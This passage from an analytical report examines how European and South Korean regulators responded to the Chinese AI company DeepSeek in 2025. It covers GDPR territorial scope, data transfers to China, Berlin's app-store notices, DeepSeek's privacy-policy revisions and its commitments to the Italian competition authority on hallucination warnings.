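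DeepSeek might also cite a passage near the end of the judgment, where the court observed that in two rulings of Italy's highest court, the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy. Taken literally, this would mean the Garante could not penalise DeepSeek. But the passage concerns cross-border processing by companies with a base in the EU, and the court accepted in the same judgment that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI in January 2024, before the Irish authority recognised any such base. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with Article 3(2) of the GDPR, which is meant to cover companies with no office in the EU.

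## What did other regulators do, and did DeepSeek keep to its position?

By the end of February 2025, data protection authorities in at least nine other EU countries had questioned DeepSeek, opened an investigation or warned the public about it. There is no public sign that DeepSeek withdrew its claim that the GDPR did not apply, but it soon stopped acting as if the claim were true. It added European terms to its privacy policy about two weeks after the Garante's order and appointed an EU representative in May. It did not do what the Berlin authority asked, which would have been far more burdensome.

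### Many authorities, no leader

DeepSeek had no base in the EU, so it had no lead regulator there. On 29 January Pollina pointed out that DeepSeek had not designated Ireland as its EU headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek anyway, but asked only about the data of people in Ireland. Every other national authority could do the same for its own residents, and Germany's states have their own authorities.

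Christakis and Raj surveyed the responses a year later. The main ones fall into three groups.

| Response in early 2025 | Authorities | Outcome reported by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to DeepSeek | Ireland, France, Croatia | None |
| Public warnings | Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Lithuania | None beyond the warnings |
| Investigations | Greece, several German states | An EU representative; notices from Berlin to Apple and Google |

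The groups overlap slightly because the Dutch authority also announced an investigation. Christakis later wrote of investigations in 13 European jurisdictions, but that count is too high. His survey with Raj includes Spain and Portugal, where it reports only a complaint from a consumer organisation.

Other regulators gave users practical warnings. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chat, and said that unless DeepSeek had an EU representative, it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for them to exercise their rights. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, said that users who upload documents about other people may be sending those people's data to China without their knowledge. Poland's Personal Data Protection Office recommended "extreme caution", citing the storage of data in China and the Chinese government's powers to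 access it. *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, from Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate, gave similar advice.

An authority can issue a warning without DeepSeek's cooperation and without first deciding whether the GDPR applies. But warnings help only the people who read them, and they don't protect data DeepSeek already holds.

The Lithuanian authority also announced that the EDPB would discuss DeepSeek on 11 February. At that meeting, the board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover data protection enforcement against AI services generally. It also planned a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters (Foo, 2025, *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*). The task force helps national authorities coordinate, but it cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. Christakis and Raj mention no joint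 finding on DeepSeek.

### Greece

The Greek case began on 30 January 2025, when Homo Digitalis, a civil society organisation, asked the Greek data protection authority to use its investigative powers, as it recounts in *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority Investigates DeepSeek*. A week later the authority announced an investigation on its own initiative into whether the app was lawful under the GDPR, noting that it was available in Greece. The announcement, *Hellenic DPA investigation of AI application and spyware*, does not narrow the inquiry further.

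On 21 May the authority ruled in an interim decision that the Hangzhou company fell within the GDPR's territorial scope, and ordered it to designate an EU representative. On 28 May the company told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed the investigation the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*, an entry in a tracker of regulatory decisions.

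The Garante had found the same breach in January, and DeepSeek had left it uncorrected for four months. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by concentrating on duties that a company has either met or not met. The Greek case supports this, although appointing an EU representative is also one of the easiest demands for a company to meet, because DeepSeek did not have to change what it collected, where it stored the data or how it trained its models.

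It is unclear whether the Greek authority ever decided the wider question of lawfulness. Digital Policy Alert reports that the authority closed its investigation into the app, but Christakis and Raj describe the closed case as one about the representative.

Appointing Prighter did not give DeepSeek a lead regulator either. A representative is a point of contact and does not count as an establishment, so the Austrian authority did not take over the other cases. A month later the Berlin authority still said DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU.

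### Berlin

Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that German state authorities began a coordinated investigation on 14 February 2025, initially into whether DeepSeek had an EU representative. On 6 May, Berlin's authority asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there, but DeepSeek did none of these.

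On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone report illegal content to a hosting service. The Commissioner coordinated with its counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and first informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany.

A notice under Article 16 obliges the store to review the complaint and decide, but not to remove the app. The store can become liable if the notice would let a diligent provider see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Berlin's notice depended on an assessment of Chinese law and a disputed reading of the GDPR, so it probably fell short of that standard.

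Google and Apple kept DeepSeek in their app stores, and people in Germany could still download it from both in January 2026. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported in September that Google had refused to remove the app, and Christakis writes that Apple declined as well.

Christakis and Raj worry that notices like these make Apple and Google decide complicated privacy disputes, and that the stores could treat the same app differently in each EU country. These are reasonable concerns, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU, while Apple and Google both had Irish companies that Berlin could reach. A binding order against DeepSeek might have given the stores a firmer reason to act, but in its press release the authority describes only a request to the company.

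### Was the data "transferred" to China?

Meike Kamp, the Berlin data protection commissioner, argued mainly that DeepSeek had breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR. This article is part of Chapter V, which covers transfers outside the EU, and it requires safeguards for transfers to countries that, like China, have no adequacy finding. Kamp said DeepSeek had produced no convincing evidence that German users' data had equivalent protection in China. She cited the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access and users' lack of effective legal remedies there.

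In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis objects that the GDPR's transfer rules may be the wrong ones to apply. Under the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2021, a transfer occurs when a controller or processor covered by the GDPR discloses data to another controller or processor outside the EU. (A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.) Someone in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek gives their own data directly to a Chinese controller, which is not a transfer according to the first example in the guidelines.

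Christakis is right about the data sent from the user's phone to DeepSeek. But the Berlin regulator also said that DeepSeek passed the data to "Chinese data processors", which is a separate step. Under the same guidelines, a company outside the EU that falls under Article 3(2) must follow Chapter V when it discloses data to another company in a third country. If DeepSeek gave German users' questions to a separate Chinese cloud company, that could be a transfer even though the data had already reached China.

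There is some evidence that DeepSeek shared data in this way. It says in its privacy policy that outside service providers and other companies in its group process users' data. South Korea's regulator found that it had sent the content of users' questions to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. But that finding concerned Korean users, and Berlin did not name the processors it had in mind. Christakis does not rule out that some Chapter V transfers take place. His objection therefore weakens Berlin's case but does not defeat it.

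The legal basis a regulator chooses affects what each side has to show. Under Chapter V, DeepSeek would have to demonstrate suitable safeguards before sending the data on. If the regulator didn't rely on Chapter V, DeepSeek would still need a lawful reason to use the data and adequate security for it, but the regulator would have to identify a failure to meet those requirements. The Garante had taken this second approach when it cited the security duty in Article 32, and Christakis and Raj consider it more precise than Berlin's.

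DeepSeek's wording has since moved towards the argument that there is no transfer. In February 2025 the company told European users that storage in China "may be a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer". According to Christakis, that sentence was still in place in December 2025. By February 2026 DeepSeek had removed it from the European section and wrote there that it "directly" collected, processed and stored the data in China.

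### The new privacy policy

DeepSeek (2025) issued its first policy with European terms on 14 February 2025. For users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, it added a table matching each purpose to a legal basis. For example, DeepSeek relied mainly on the contract with the user for running the chatbot, and on its legitimate interests or, in some cases, consent for training.

The Garante had asked for this kind of information on 28 January, initially allowing 20 days for a reply. The new policy came 17 days after the request. This suggests that the Companies could have answered at least part of the letter on time, although the policy was not a formal answer and they might not have written it without the order.

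DeepSeek also removed users' typing patterns from the list of data it collected, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* noted. The company later told the South Korean regulator that it had never gathered such data and had written that passage before deciding what to collect. DeepSeek continued to store data in China. Christakis writes that the December 2024 policy did not include where the data went, but this seems wrong. The Garante took the storage location from that policy, and his own paper with Raj describes the disclosure as candid.

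DeepSeek's new privacy terms did not satisfy regulators. *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms* (Hersey, 2025) described them as an apparent attempt to comply with some parts of the law while the German investigation continued. Several authorities renewed their enquiries after the revision, and the UK's regulator also wrote to the company, according to LexisNexis' *ICO seeks answers on DeepSeek’s UK data protection* (2025).

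Accounts conflict on when the policy first named an EU representative. In one passage, Christakis and Raj say the 14 February 2025 version did. That version names no representative and directs privacy requests to DeepSeek's own email address, which is consistent with DeepSeek appointing Prighter as its representative three months later. Elsewhere, Christakis and Raj say the 22 December 2025 version names a representative. The 10 February 2026 version names Prighter for both the EU and the UK (DeepSeek, 2026). The first mention therefore probably came between late May and December 2025.

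The sources also conflict on whether users could opt out of training. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek gave EU users no clear way to keep their conversations out of its training data. In a later, more specific article, Christakis quotes the policy's right to opt out and mentions a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". He adds that regulators would find it hard to check whether DeepSeek honours the choice.

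### The AGCM case

In Italy, DeepSeek cooperated most visibly with the competition authority, the AGCM. On 2 April 2025 the AGCM opened a case because it suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce.

DeepSeek was slow to start cooperating. It asked to see the case file in late August, offered commitments on 15 September and attended a hearing the next day. It answered the questions in the AGCM's opening letter only on 22 September, almost six months after the AGCM sent them. On 16 December the AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

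DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian under the chat box and on the registration page, and a further warning in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also promised to translate its terms of use and to work on reducing hallucinations. The commitments have no end date. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out, and the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million if it does not comply. In April 2026 the AGCM announced the outcome, together with similar commitments from Mistral, a French AI company, and the chatbot service NOVA AI (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). The AGCM said the permanent warnings were now in place.

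The AGCM said the Italian terms would be the site's first national version. This is true at most in a narrow sense, because DeepSeek had submitted a privacy policy in Korean that March, with terms specific to South Korea.

### Did these steps concede that the GDPR applied?

None of them is a formal admission. A company can add European terms as a precaution, and DeepSeek appointed Prighter after an authority had ordered it to have a representative. The AGCM case concerned consumer law and ended without a finding, so it did not settle any question about the GDPR.

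Appointing a representative comes closest to conceding that the GDPR applies, since Article 27 requires one only from companies that fall under Article 3(2). Prighter represents DeepSeek for the whole EU, and the European terms cover everyone in the European Economic Area, with no exception for Italy. DeepSeek might say it was only obeying the Greek authority, but it would find it hard to publish both and still maintain that the GDPR is irrelevant to the service as a whole.

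The AGCM commitments matter more as evidence of what DeepSeek does in Italy. A company with no plans to enter the Italian market would have little reason to commit indefinitely to providing Italian terms to visitors with Italian internet addresses. Under the targeting test, those terms also weaken DeepSeek's best argument, that it had not adapted the service to any EU country. The Garante could therefore use the commitments that settled the AGCM case as evidence in its own case. However, they concern the service from 2026 onwards and are much weaker evidence of DeepSeek's intentions in January 2025.

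### Why South Korea was different

In South Korea, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected local privacy law when it launched worldwide. It withdrew its app from the Korean stores on 15 February 2025 at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative, and let users opt out of having their questions used for training. On 10 April it stopped new transfers of users' questions to Volcano Engine. On 24 April the regulator reported, among other findings, that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without consent, and it recommended further corrections. DeepSeek accepted them, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

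Christakis and Raj offer two explanations for the contrast with Europe. One is that DeepSeek cooperated only where a regulator could hurt it or the market mattered. South Korea's regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, a much more serious threat to an AI company than an order to rewrite its privacy policy. They also suggest that South Korea may have been worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country, but they give no user or revenue figures to support this.

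The other explanation is that DeepSeek was too small to keep up with the requests. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees in January 2025, and regulators in a dozen countries were writing to it within weeks. This would help explain the hurried reply to the Garante, but it is less convincing for Berlin. Berlin's request came after DeepSeek had dealt with the Korean regulator's demands, and in the same month DeepSeek satisfied the Greek regulator in a week.

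How hard each demand was to meet may explain DeepSeek's responses better than either account. Greece wanted DeepSeek to appoint a representative, and South Korea wanted corrections that it could make while keeping its servers in China. Berlin wanted it to leave the German app stores, stop the data transfers, or show that data in China was protected to a European standard. A Chinese company has little control over its government's powers to obtain data, so DeepSeek may have refused because it saw no way to comply and keep its German users.
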